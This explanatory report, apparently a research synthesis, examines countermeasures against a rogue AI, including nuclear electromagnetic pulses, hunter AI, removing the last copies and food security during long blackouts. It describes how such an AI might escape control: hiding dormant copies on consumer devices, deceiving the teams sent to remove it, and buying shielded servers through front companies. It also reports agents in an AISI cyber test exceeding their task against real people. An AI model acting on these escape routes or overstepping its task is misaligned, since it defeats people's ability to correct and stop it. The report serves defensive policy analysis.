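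The United States has enough warheads for the smaller figures. Its stockpile is about 3,700, of which some 1,700 are deployed, so 150 would be less than a tenth of the deployed force. Vermeer says the attack would also need suitably designed weapons and missiles that can deliver them to the right places. He assumes the government would have these, or could practically acquire them, for a limited set of targets such as all of one nation's data centers, but he doesn't assume this for hundreds of detonations around the world.

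Covering even a tenth of the world's land with pulses might be far more than necessary, since data centers cluster in a few regions. But attackers can target a smaller area only if they know which regions the AI is using, and then cutting the power there would probably be better. Pulses are most attractive when nobody knows where the AI is, but they also require the most weapons then because they have to cover everywhere it might be.

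The detonations could not all happen at once. Each one ionizes the upper air, stripping electrons from its molecules, so the air conducts electricity and weakens any new pulse. Vermeer says the attackers would have to wait an unknown length of time before the next detonation. Explosions on opposite sides of the world would presumably not interfere with each other, but neighboring ones over the same country would. The first explosion would therefore warn an AI in places not yet hit, and it might have time to shut down some of its machines and disconnect their cables. Governments watching the launches would also have to decide how to respond while more missiles were on their way.

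### The tests of 1962

The only direct evidence comes from a few high-altitude nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union carried out in 1962. On 9 July the United States detonated a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 kilometers above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometers away, about 300 streetlights went out, burglar alarms sounded and a telephone link between islands failed, but most of Honolulu kept its electricity.

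Later writers have sometimes exaggerated the test's effects. Pry (2017), in *Nuclear EMP Attack Scenarios and Combined-Arms Cyber Warfare*, quotes an article from a Chinese air force university claiming that the test overloaded Honolulu's power grid. Savage and colleagues also reject the argument, made by others, that the minor damage proves the danger is small. Hawaii was far from the explosion and received a field well below the worst case, and its power lines were short because the islands are small. Its electronics used vacuum tubes and its grid relied on mechanical relays, both much hardier than modern chips.

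The Soviet tests took place over land, in Kazakhstan, so Savage and colleagues consider them more relevant. The pulses damaged power-line insulators, communication lines, diesel generators, and radar systems. Soviet scientists later reported that one test, in October 1962, had blown the fuses along a telephone line about 570 kilometers long. The failures on long lines fit the theory of E1 and E3. The damage to diesel generators matters because data centers rely on them for backup power. But the region was mostly desert, its equipment was old even then, and it had nothing comparable to a modern data center.

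Starfish Prime also left a belt of radiation around the Earth that disabled several satellites over the following months. Low orbits now hold thousands of satellites, many of which carry communications. A campaign of 150 detonations could ruin a large share of these satellites, and people would badly need satellite communications if ground networks had failed.

Neither country has repeated the experiment. Both signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in outer space, so an American HEMP attack would breach it unless the United States withdrew first. Engineers have since relied on calculations, laboratory pulses and underground tests. Practical Engineering's *How Would a Nuclear EMP Affect the Power Grid?* (2022) says that the most comprehensive research is classified, so the public debate relies on incomplete evidence.

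### The dispute over the power grid

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research organization whose members are mostly power companies, conducted the most detailed public study of the effects on the American grid. The three-year study ended in April 2019. According to EPRI (2019), researchers used laboratory tests of grid equipment and scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, to estimate how the high-voltage transmission system would respond to E1, E2 and E3, separately and together.

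EPRI's main finding was that a HEMP could damage a good deal of the grid's electronics and cause a regional voltage collapse. According to Power Magazine, EPRI found no support for the idea that it would cause a nationwide blackout lasting many months or years. In an earlier assessment of E3 alone, EPRI reported that voltage could collapse across several states or a larger area in some scenarios, but none brought down the whole national grid.

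Large transformers matter most in this dispute because they are custom-made and can take more than a year to replace. Losing hundreds of them could leave parts of a country without power for a very long time. In 2017 EPRI calculated that hundreds or thousands of American transformers might carry unusually high currents during E3, but that only three to 14, depending on the scenario, risked damage from overheating. If this is right, E3 would shut down the grid without wrecking it, and operators could restore power in days or weeks if enough of their control equipment had survived E1.

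The EMP Commission, which the US Congress set up in 2001 to assess the danger of such an attack, was much more pessimistic. It warned that a pulse could cause blackouts long enough to threaten the survival of American society. Pry, who wrote for the commission, says that millions of people could die. Engineers at Metatech, the company where Savage and his colleagues worked, carried out much of the commission's testing. In its summary of their later reports, FERC, the US energy regulator, describes HEMP as potentially as devastating to the grid as an extreme solar storm, and identifies the communications and controls in substations as a particular weakness.

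The two sides differ partly because their tests gave different results. The grid has more than a million protective relays, devices that detect a fault and disconnect the affected line. EDTF (2019), a critique by the US Air Force's Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, argues that EPRI's tests led EPRI to estimate much lower relay failure rates than the commission's tests had suggested. If too many relays break, transformers and lines lose their protection, and operators cannot safely restart the grid.

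They also assumed different attacks. The task force objects that EPRI chose locations for the explosion that would not produce the strongest possible fields over the United States, and that it did not consider several explosions together. EEI, a trade association for power companies, confirms the last point in *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*, which describes the study as covering a single burst. OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019) traces the critique to a meeting of nearly 200 military, government, academic and industry experts.

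EPRI also studied less of the grid than headlines suggested. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* lists power plants, local distribution lines, renewable energy, natural gas, water and telecommunications as needing further research. Randy Horton, who led the work, warned readers not to conclude that EPRI had solved the problem, because a pulse "would hit everything". A surviving substation is of little use if the power plant that supplies it has failed or has no gas.

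Both sides have interests that could influence their judgment. EPRI told the Senate in written testimony that its members supply about 90% of American electricity. Those members would have to pay for much of any protection that Congress required. Metatech specializes in electromagnetic threats, and the commission was set up to investigate one. But the disagreement comes mostly from test results and assumptions that outsiders can examine.

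Newer work has filled some gaps but has not settled the argument. Daily Energy Insider's *Oak Ridge researchers guide study of high-altitude EMP threats to power plants* reports that scientists at Oak Ridge combined measurements and simulations to estimate how a pulse would affect generating equipment, and produced a tool that utilities can use to check their own plants. MITRE still warns that a nuclear pulse could wipe out the entire American grid.

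For a single explosion, EPRI's conclusion about transformers seems better supported, because it rests on a detailed calculation for the actual grid. But it doesn't apply to a campaign against a rogue AI. Vermeer's figures imply dozens of explosions over one large country, all intended to produce nearly the strongest possible field. More relays would fail, and every region might lose power at once, leaving none able to help restart the others. In that case the commission's warnings may be closer to the truth, even if they exaggerate the effect of one weapon.

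### Whether people would lose more than the AI

The evidence suggests that a pulse would damage the public grid more reliably than servers, because power lines run unshielded for hundreds of kilometers, while servers sit inside buildings behind surge protectors and backup supplies. An attack meant to destroy the AI's computers might therefore mainly cause a blackout, and data centers with enough diesel could keep running through the first days of it. Crews would have to find and replace the damaged relays and controls before they could restore power.

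The AI would also lose some of its backup power if generators failed as they did in Kazakhstan. Fuel deliveries would become difficult too, although Savage and colleagues think only a small fraction of vehicles would stop working. They consider a gasoline shortage more likely, because the blackout would disrupt supply. An AI that still relied on human technicians would be in trouble in a society struggling to feed itself.

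Vermeer assumes an AI that needs no human maintainers. It might control shielded robots that the pulse would barely affect, or restore itself from backups. In either case, people would have crippled the computers, communications and power supplies they needed to fight it, which Vermeer calls extremely counterproductive.

Military facilities are the best protected against a pulse. The US Defense Department has standards for shielding the sites it needs in a nuclear war, with metal enclosures and filters on every cable. This could help people, because some part of the government would still have working computers and radios after the attack, but it would help the AI if it had already gained access to those systems. Civilian companies can buy the same kind of protection, and an AI with money and a front company could order a shielded server room long before anyone decided to attack it.

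The attack would make the most sense against an AI that depended on large amounts of ordinary, unprotected hardware and had few hidden backups. A swarm of modest agents on home and office computers fits this description best, since many of those machines sit in lightly built houses and are plugged into long cables. However, such a swarm would rarely threaten humanity's survival, and only a threat that serious would justify the damage to everyone else. The case for an attack would be stronger against a more capable AI, but such an AI would be less likely to have left itself exposed.

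### How other nuclear powers would see the launch

Warning satellites detect the heat of a missile launch within about a minute, but they can't tell whether the warhead will explode in space or on a city. Vermeer argues that, unless the United States had credibly signaled its purpose to other countries, the attack would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike. He writes that nuclear-armed opponents, and possibly partner nations, might respond in kind. The resulting nuclear war could itself be an existential threat.

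Pry, by contrast, claims that Russia, China, North Korea and Iran seem to class a nuclear pulse with cyberattacks rather than acts of nuclear war, because the explosion itself doesn't kill anyone on the ground. If he were right, they might be slower to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Pry's own evidence doesn't support much optimism. The military writings he quotes describe how a pulse could defeat an enemy, but contain little about how the writers' own governments would respond if they were hit by one. Two of his Russian examples treat a pulse as a grave act of war. A 2006 newspaper article calls such weapons destabilizing and suited to a first strike, because they could disable a country's command systems, radars and missiles. Pry also reports that in 1999 a senior member of the Russian parliament told visiting American politicians that Russia could, hypothetically, retaliate for NATO's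 bombing of Yugoslavia with a single high-altitude explosion.

Russia's published nuclear policy is better evidence than magazine articles, and it supports the same conclusion. In 2020 the government listed circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons. They include reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading for Russian territory, and attacks on important sites whose loss would undermine Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A HEMP campaign over Russia would plausibly meet both conditions. Leaving Russia and China out would avoid this, but the AI could then keep running in two very large countries. The pulse can also cross borders. In the example from Savage and colleagues, it reached places more than 900 kilometers from the point beneath the explosion.

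A research rocket has already caused one false alarm about this kind of attack. Norwegian and American scientists launched it from Norway on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a fast-rising object that resembled an American submarine-launched missile. One fear was that it would explode at high altitude and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, but within minutes the military concluded that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar operators.

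That case involved one rocket, launched at a time of good relations, which fell harmlessly into the sea. A HEMP campaign would involve dozens of missiles that actually carried nuclear weapons and would explode over the countries watching them. Governments would have perhaps half an hour from the first launch, and less if the missiles came from submarines.

Telling other governments in advance would reduce the danger, but they would have to believe the message. A country planning a surprise attack could also claim that its missiles were aimed at a rogue AI. To be convincing, the United States might have to share its evidence about the AI, let foreign officers observe the preparations and give the time and place of every detonation. It would also need to communicate through channels that the AI could neither read nor fake. All of this would take time, and the speed of acting alone was Vermeer's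 main reason for considering a HEMP.

In the safest version, each nuclear power would agree to the plan and set off the weapons above its own territory, with the consent of neighbors within range. Nobody would then have to guess where a foreign missile was going. But governments that trusted each other enough for this could order their own power companies and data centers to shut down instead. That would keep the equipment intact for the recovery, and they would need a pulse only for machines they could neither find nor switch off.

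## Hunting the AI with other AI and removing the last copies

People could use software to attack copies of a rogue AI that they can't find or switch off. Vermeer describes two versions. Hunter AI would spread to the machines the rogue occupies and remove it. Digital vermin would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue needs, rather than remove it. Both would leave cables, power lines and buildings intact, and Vermeer expects them to do less damage than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown. Nobody is known to have built either. Hall describes hunter AI as far more speculative than the usual ways of isolating a system.

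### What the tools would have to do

Vermeer credits digital vermin to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, who had imagined digital organisms that escape from a simulation and go feral on real computers. As a weapon, they would resemble cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, except that the vermin would do useless calculations. Vermeer lists three requirements for each tool:

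| | Digital vermin | Hunter AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaking in** | Get into new systems, stay there and run their own programs | The same |
| **Facing the rogue** | Change their own code enough to occupy new kinds of systems and compete for computing power | Disrupt, contain or remove an adaptable opponent that has a lot of computing power |
| **Human control** | Ideally, a built-in kill switch | Stay under human control, or reliably share human aims |

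He assumes that break-ins would be practical by then, because the rogue would presumably have the same skill. But they would fail if the rogue had secured its machines against newcomers, as some ordinary malicious software already does. Conficker, a worm (a self-spreading program) that appeared in 2008, closed the security hole it had used to get in.

Vermeer treats the vermin's kill switch as optional, because stopping the AI might matter more than removing the vermin afterwards, and because the AI might find the switch and use it. He is unsure whether the vermin could keep changing fast enough to survive against a powerful AI. Gruetzemacher adds that the competition for computing power might at least help people locate the AI.

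The vermin would work best on machines the AI had not yet reached. A leading model can take up almost all the memory of an eight-chip server, so vermin that had already taken a tenth of that memory would leave too little room for the model. If they arrived after the AI, they would get only the small amount of memory left over, and the AI could delete them. But owners who still control machines the AI has not reached can secure or disconnect them instead of filling them with useless calculations.

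### How well AI can already break into networks

AI systems became much better at breaking into computers during 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a harder simulation, with stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. The two OpenAI models in the title reached the goal in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

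GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At the lower price, attacking 100,000 similar networks would cost about $17 million, which any large government could afford. A rogue AI with enough computing power could carry out the same attacks.

Automated protection was running during the test, but no person or AI responded to the break-in. A rogue AI would defend its machines, and overcoming that defence is the hardest part of a hunter's job. The network was also small, without the cloud services and real users of a normal company, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, though a government would presumably do the same for a hunter. Peter Haigh of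 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It had spent five months building the network, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

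A hunter would also have to recognize a copy of the AI, delete it and close the security hole that let it in, without breaking a hospital or bank system on the same machine. There is less evidence on these skills. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software and repaired 68%. The contestants could inspect the code freely, and nobody was trying to stop the repairs.

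A hunter AI might be only slightly more skilled than the rogue. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, did about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A hunter built on the newest closed model might be about half a year ahead of a rogue that began as an open-weight model, but it would have no lead if the rogue was also the newest model.

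### Whether a hunter could win and stay under control

Vermeer classifies both tools as "tool AI", meaning narrow systems with little or no freedom to act on their own. The hunter he describes doesn't fit that label well, because it would have to pursue an opponent that hides and changes tactics, on machines nobody is watching. Vermeer suspects that a hunter able to win may not be able to stay under human control. Gruetzemacher thinks an effective hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as the rogue.

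Controls on the hunter AI, such as human approval of each deletion, would slow it down. If 1,000 reviewers each took five minutes per deletion, they could approve 12,000 an hour, or a million in about three and a half days of continuous work. That would be fast enough if the rogue AI had stopped spreading, but far too slow if it could still copy itself to a new data center in minutes. Vermeer suggests that other AI systems could supervise the hunter instead, but warns that their restrictions might also make it too weak to compete with the rogue AI.

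Agents doing this kind of work have already exceeded their instructions. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) follows up an incident in which agents in a cyber test went outside their task and took sustained action against real people. This happened in a small number of runs, and the agents used internet access that AISI had given them for the test. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, restricted internet access and started monitoring the tests as they ran. A hunter would need wide access to the internet, and its operators might be unable to monitor it on a machine that the rogue controlled. The incident shows that operators can't yet count on such agents to keep to their task, though it doesn't show that a hunter would turn against people in general.

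If the AI used for hunting were built from the same model as the rogue, it would match the rogue's abilities, but it might also share whatever made the rogue go wrong, or be open to persuasion by it. An older, better understood model would be easier to trust but more likely to be defeated by the rogue.

Vermeer is optimistic mainly because the hunter could have more computing power than the rogue AI. The rogue AI might have to break into scattered machines to get computing power, while a government could give the hunter whole data centers. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the 946-megawatt Colossus 2 site would provide the equivalent of more than 100,000 eight-chip servers. If capability in practice depends on computing power, he argues, the extra computing power could make up for the restrictions needed to keep the hunter under control.

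That advantage disappears if the rogue controls the data centers. An entrenched AI might well control them, particularly if it began inside one of the companies that own them. People would then have to physically retake some of the data centers, erase the servers and reinstall their software before they could run a hunter. They would also need to be confident that the rogue could not read the hunter's plans or alter its code. The defenders themselves might also have left the hunter without data centers by cutting the power or closing the sites to contain the rogue.

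More computing power also can't give a hunter access to a disconnected drive or legal permission to enter a machine in another country. The hunter has to remove every copy, because the rogue can survive with just one. Vermeer's argument is most convincing for a swarm of modest agents on home and office computers, which would have little hardware of its own and be easier to outmatch.

Vermeer concludes that AI tools look more likely to work than nuclear pulses or an internet shutdown, but that they are highly speculative and carry their own risks. This is a weak endorsement, since he doubts that either of the other two would work. The evidence is also uneven, because engineers have decades of evidence about the weaknesses of networks and nuclear pulses but have never tested a hunter AI against a capable AI.

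Building an AI to hunt the rogue would probably take too long during the crisis, so a government would need to have one ready. That AI would be designed to break into computers and stay there, and criminals, a hostile state or the rogue itself might try to steal it.

### Earlier attempts to clean infected machines

Engineers, police and vigilantes have tried simpler versions of these tools against ordinary malware. A rogue AI should be harder to remove because, unlike that malware, it could devise new plans when attacked.

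| | Machines | What it removed | What survived | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Welchia worm, 2003** | No reliable count. Its target, the Blaster worm, infected at least 8 million | Blaster, and the security hole it used | Blaster was still spreading a year later | Network failures at an airline, the US Navy and the State Department |
| **Conficker response, from 2008** | About 9 to 15 million infected, by early estimates | The worm's main link to its controllers | About a million infected machines six years later | Few |
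| **BrickerBot, 2017** | More than 10 million, according to its author | The software of insecure devices, which usually ruined them | Other botnets of the same kind | Broken equipment, including about 60,000 modems in India |
| **FBI operation against PlugX, 2024–2025** | 4,258 computers and networks in the United States | The PlugX spying program | Copies abroad and on USB drives | None reported |

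The computer worm Welchia is the closest precedent for an AI that hunts another AI. An unknown programmer released it on 18 August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm appeared. Welchia entered Windows computers through the same flaw as Blaster, deleted Blaster, installed Microsoft's patch and scanned for more computers to infect. It recognized Blaster by its file name, so it missed variants with other names.

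Welchia did most of its harm while searching for new computers, because it sent out so many messages that it clogged whole networks. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada and, in September, the system that the State Department used to check visa applicants. Its author had programmed it to delete itself after a set date. Hunters spreading through hospitals and power companies could cause similar failures even if every deletion went perfectly.

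The response to Conficker was more successful at containing the worm than at eradicating it. The worm generated a new list of website names each day and contacted some of them for instructions. Microsoft, security researchers and the organizations that manage internet names worked together to register or block those names first. The worm's creators then raised the list from 250 names a day to 50,000, spread over more than 100 countries' domains, and the group blocked most of those too. However, a later version could also pass updates directly between infected machines.

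The group did not delete the worm from people's computers. Microsoft had released a fix a month before Conficker appeared, but many owners never installed it. Six years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology studied the remaining infections and found that national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference. Some of the machines still infected probably had no one maintaining them.

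BrickerBot was much more destructive. It ruined poorly secured cameras, routers and similar devices so that Mirai, a program that had used hundreds of thousands of such devices to attack websites, could not take them over. Its author claimed that it ruined 10 million devices, but nobody has confirmed that figure. This was a cruder form of what digital vermin would do, since it denied Mirai the hardware without finding every copy of the program. BrickerBot also left ordinary customers without internet service until someone repaired or replaced their modems.

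The PlugX operation was the most careful and the smallest of the four. Chinese state-backed hackers had used the PlugX program for spying, and French police and the security company Sekoia had gained access to a server that controlled it. PlugX contained a command to delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it did no other harm, obtained warrants from an American court, and sent it to infected computers in the United States. A rogue AI would be unlikely to have a command that defenders could use this way.

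PlugX had spread much further than the warrants reached. Over six months, Sekoia had recorded contacts from almost 2.5 million internet addresses in about 170 countries, though one machine can use many addresses. The program could also spread on USB drives, and deleting it from a computer left copies on any infected drives that were unplugged at the time. France offered the same clean-up to other governments, but each had to decide whether its own law allowed the police to alter private computers. An international hunt for a rogue AI would face the same legal question unless governments had settled it beforehand.

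Malicious software can also come back after a successful clean-up. In January 2021, police in several countries seized the servers behind Emotet, which had infected about 1.6 million computers in less than a year. They used the servers to send the infected machines an update that would uninstall Emotet on 25 April. Emotet was spreading again by November, because some of the people behind it were still free and had rebuilt the network. A rogue AI with one working copy left could spread again without outside help.

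Software companies could send a hunter through their update services to machines whose owners wanted it, without breaking in. Microsoft, Apple and Google can already reach billions of devices this way, and Microsoft has distributed a removal tool for common malicious programs through updates since 2005. A hunter sent this way would be much easier to control than a program that spreads by itself, and would avoid most of the legal difficulties. However, it would not reach machines where the AI had turned off updates, and the AI could spread through any update service it took over.

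A hunter released in a hurry could crash the computers it is sent to search. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Staff spent days repairing many of them by hand. Anyone releasing a hunter would be under far more pressure to skip testing than CrowdStrike was.

### Why hunters would work better after containment

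Vermeer suggests that people could release hunter AIs first and then shut down the internet to limit the rogue AI's spread. Gruetzemacher favors the opposite order because containment has to stop the AI quickly, and a hunter cannot immediately cut off its electricity, networks or hardware as other measures can.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose an AI has 10,000 copies and increases them by 20% a day, while hunters remove 10% of all copies each day. The total still grows by 8% a day and reaches about 100,000 after a month. If containment stops all new copying, the same hunters reduce the 10,000 copies to about 420 in a month, and to fewer than one after 88 days. This assumes they keep finding 10% of the remaining copies each day. In practice they would probably slow down, because they would find the easiest copies first.

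Containment would hinder the hunter AIs, which need networks to reach the rogue AI. After a full internet shutdown, people would have to carry the hunters to each site on drives. Segmentation would hinder them less, because they could search each part of the internet over its internal network, running from a data center that engineers had already checked.

Gruetzemacher warns that reconnecting while copies remain could restore almost all of the original danger. If the number of copies doubled each day, a single copy would become more than 16,000 in two weeks, given enough hardware. The AI would also have had a chance to learn how people responded. The first attempt would have used up fuel, spare parts and public patience, so the same measures might be harder to impose again.

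A contained copy could also resist removal if it is still running inside a closed network. Gruetzemacher warns that it could deceive or persuade the people sent to remove it, perhaps the same way it first escaped control. Teams could reduce this risk by shutting machines down and examining their drives from a separate computer, so that nobody has to interact with a running copy.

### Proving that no copy is left

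Even a large search that finds no copies of the AI can't rule out that many remain. Suppose the world has ten billion computers and phones, and inspectors check a million of them at random without finding a copy. They could then say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three machines in a million are infected, which would still allow for up to about 30,000 copies.

Checking every machine would not prove the AI was gone either, unless the test never missed a copy. If 1,000 copies remained and the test detected 90% of them, about 100 would survive. Repeating the test would help only if it missed copies by chance. If the AI had hidden copies somewhere the test didn't cover, every repeat would miss them.

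Health workers faced a similar problem with smallpox. After the last natural case, in Somalia in October 1977, teams kept searching for more than two years before the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. This worked because the smallpox virus has to keep infecting people to survive, and the infection causes an obvious rash. A copy of an AI on a switched-off drive can last for years without spreading or producing any sign that it is there.

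Running copies should be much easier to rule out than stored ones, because the world's AI chips would fill only about two million servers. Inspectors could plausibly visit most of the large sites, measure their power use and account for the chips. They could also set up decoy machines to attract an AI searching for hardware. But a smaller or slower version of the model could run on ordinary equipment, so finding no copies on AI servers would rule out only those running at full size and speed.

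Stored copies could be almost anywhere, since a portable drive can hold one. Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI might put dormant copies on consumer devices before it was contained, to restart once people relaxed the restrictions. He thinks such a copy might run very slowly. Nobody has reported an AI doing this, but officials would have to consider the possibility before declaring the AI gone.

They would also have to decide what to do with copies that people, rather than the AI, had made. The developer would have backups, and investigators would want a copy to study. If the rogue began as an open-weight model, thousands of people might have downloaded the same weights, and no government could be sure that everyone had deleted them. Those downloads might be harmless if the danger came from changes the rogue had made to the model rather than from the model itself. Even if eradication succeeded,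 other developers might train a model of similar ability within months.

Officials could set a standard in advance to use in place of proof. They might require several independent teams, using different tools, to find no trace of the AI over a fixed period before anyone reconnected a region. They would then reconnect gradually and watch for new copies. Gruetzemacher's safe mode for restarting computers would fit this plan. He also argues that societies could begin to recover with the AI only contained, though recovery would be harder and more painful.

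### Replacing the machines or leaving them disconnected

Gruetzemacher thinks that replacing network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone. Companies occasionally do this on a small scale. In 2023, hackers broke into email security devices made by the American company Barracuda. Barracuda released a fix but then told affected customers to replace the devices, because it could no longer be sure that a repaired device was clean.

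More often, companies erase their machines and reinstall the software. After the NotPetya attack in June 2017, the Danish shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days. The attack had destroyed every copy of the records that controlled access to Maersk's network except one at an office in Ghana, which a power cut had by chance taken offline. Maersk needed that copy to rebuild its network. A rogue AI could likewise recover from a single copy left on a forgotten machine.

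Reinstalling software on that scale requires clean copies of the software and clean computers to install it from. Some malicious programs survive reinstallation by hiding in firmware, the built-in code that starts a machine, and only replacing the hardware is certain to remove them. Replacing everything would take years. Manufacturers sell under 300 million personal computers a year, and more than a billion are in use, besides several billion phones and the controllers in factories, vehicles and power stations. Manufacturers would first have to replace or clean the computers that run their own factories, and a careless one could put the AI back onto the new machines.

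Replacing only the AI chips would be more realistic. The world's AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, which means manufacturers add as much in about seven months as existed before, but they could hardly keep up that pace during such a crisis. The old chips would have to be destroyed, or at least kept disconnected under guard. New chips could include the license checks that existing ones lack. Replacing the chips would leave stored copies of the AI in place but remove most of the hardware that could run them well.

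The other certain method is to leave some of the containment in place permanently. If electricity returned but networks stayed off, lights and refrigerators would work, and people could still use standalone computers. But they would have to do without online payments, mobile data and most modern logistics.

Gruetzemacher warns that the AI would probably keep quiet while the networks were down, and that after months with no sign of it, people would be strongly tempted to reconnect. Each quiet month would strengthen the case for reconnecting, but a surviving AI would be just as quiet while it waited for the networks to return.

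A narrower restriction might last longer. Governments could reopen ordinary networks but keep large AI data centers disconnected, or allow them to run only approved programs under inspection. Most people would get their communications back, while a surviving copy would have trouble finding enough hardware to become dangerous again. It could still use any smaller machines it could reach.

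## Whether the measures would hurt people more than the AI

Cutting off electricity, networks or hardware to stop a rogue AI would also deprive people of things they need to stay alive. Whether this hurt people more than the AI would depend on how long each could last without them. The AI would probably outlast people in a long blackout, because people would run short of water within days and of food within weeks, while a stored copy of the AI could stay intact for years.

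### How long each side could hold out

The times below are rough.

| Side | What it needs | How long it could do without |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | Drinking water | About three days |
| | Food | Several weeks for a healthy adult |
| | Medical care | Minutes for a patient on a ventilator, days for one on dialysis, weeks for many who take daily medicine |
| | Coordination | Hours for ambulances, days for food deliveries |
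| **AI** | Electricity | No time for a running copy once backup power ends, years for a stored one |
| | New chips | Years, if the existing ones keep working |
| | Repair | Months or years, with fewer working machines each year |
| | Human labor | Days or weeks where people run the power supply, longer at a site with its own solar panels |

Water is the most urgent problem for people because cities need electricity to pump and treat it. Food would usually last longer, but distributing it would require fuel, trucks and working communications. The AI's most urgent need is electricity, but losing it is much less serious for the AI than losing water is for people, because a copy that stops can start again when the power returns.

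### Whether the AI would decline with the economy

Present AI systems depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips, so a countermeasure that wrecked the economy should weaken the AI too. Vermeer excludes this possibility by assuming an AI that does not need human maintainers.

Figures from the technology company Meta give an idea of how fast the decline might be. In 2024 its engineers reported that faulty chips or chip memory had caused 220 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training a model on 16,384 chips. If each fault had permanently disabled one chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year. At that rate, with no repairs, about 930,000 of the world's roughly two million eight-chip AI servers would still have all their chips working after one year, about 44,000 after five years and about 1,000 after ten. Many of the faults probably needed only a restart, so chips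 might last longer, but fans, cooling pumps and power supplies would also break.

Most of these servers would lose electricity long before they wore out, because the public grid needs people to run it. A few might keep running on solar power. One server uses about 240 kilowatt-hours a day, which roughly 60 kilowatts of solar panels could supply in a sunny place, with enough batteries for the night. An AI that had prepared a few such sites could run there for years without human help.

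The AI would probably decline with the economy, but too slowly to save people from a famine that began within months. A long blackout would also kill or scatter the workers the AI depended on, so people could no longer stop it by refusing to work for it, a method that would kill far fewer people.

Stored copies could last even longer than running ones, though a copy on a drive in a drawer can't start itself. Gruetzemacher describes dormant copies on consumer devices that a small program would restart. The program would check news and messages for signs that people were lifting the restrictions. It couldn't run during a blackout, but it wouldn't need to, because it would restart the copies only after power and networks returned.

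People therefore can't expect to outlast the AI by leaving the power off. A blackout could only give them time to search for copies of it, while they ran short of food and water. People can live without AI chips indefinitely, so taking away the chips but leaving the electricity on would give them as much time as they needed. Banks and hospitals that share data centers with the AI would still need other computers.

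### Food after a long loss of electricity

Several studies estimate how much food the world could grow if it lost all electricity and industry. Their scenarios involve solar storms, cyberattacks, pandemics or nuclear electromagnetic pulses rather than a rogue AI, but the effects on farming would be similar. Many of the researchers work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a non-profit that promotes preparation for such events.

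*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed estimate of harvests. It covers wheat, corn, rice and soybeans, which provide 57% of the calories in the human diet. The researchers used maps of current yields to estimate how yields vary with fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They then reduced the inputs that depend on industry and calculated the new yields in two phases.

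In the first year, farmers lose irrigation that relies on powered pumps and have only about a tenth of their usual fertilizer and pesticides, from leftover stocks. They can still use tractors, because the world's stored diesel would cover a little over a year of farm demand. Average yields fall by 15% for soybeans, 30% for corn, 32% for rice and 37% for wheat. From the second year on, farmers have no fuel, factory-made fertilizer or pesticides, and work the land with cattle. Yields are then 35% below normal for rice, 42% for soybeans and 48% for wheat and corn.

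Regions with the most industrial farming lose the most. North America and Oceania end up with almost 48% less, while Africa loses about 26% on average over both phases. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75%.

Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would probably be larger, because they had no suitable data on seeds, crop varieties or farmers' skills. Most corn grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy each year, and seed saved from those plants might yield much less. An earlier estimate of a 60% loss assumed that yields would return to preindustrial levels. The model also implies, oddly, that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, a result the researchers suspect may come from poorly matched data.

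Halving the harvest wouldn't necessarily halve the food people could eat, since much of the world's corn and soybeans goes to animals. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that people would slaughter most livestock in the first year and then eat those crops instead, and that some transport would keep working. The world's food reserves normally last only four to seven months, so a disaster shortly before a harvest would be much more dangerous than one shortly after it.

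Countries that import food would also lose part of that supply. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applies the second-phase yields to a model of world trade in which each country's exports fall in proportion to its harvest. In the model, most countries lose 25 to 50% of their food imports. This is a minimum, because the model leaves out export bans and the loss of ships and trucks. A government that couldn't feed its own people would probably stop exports entirely.

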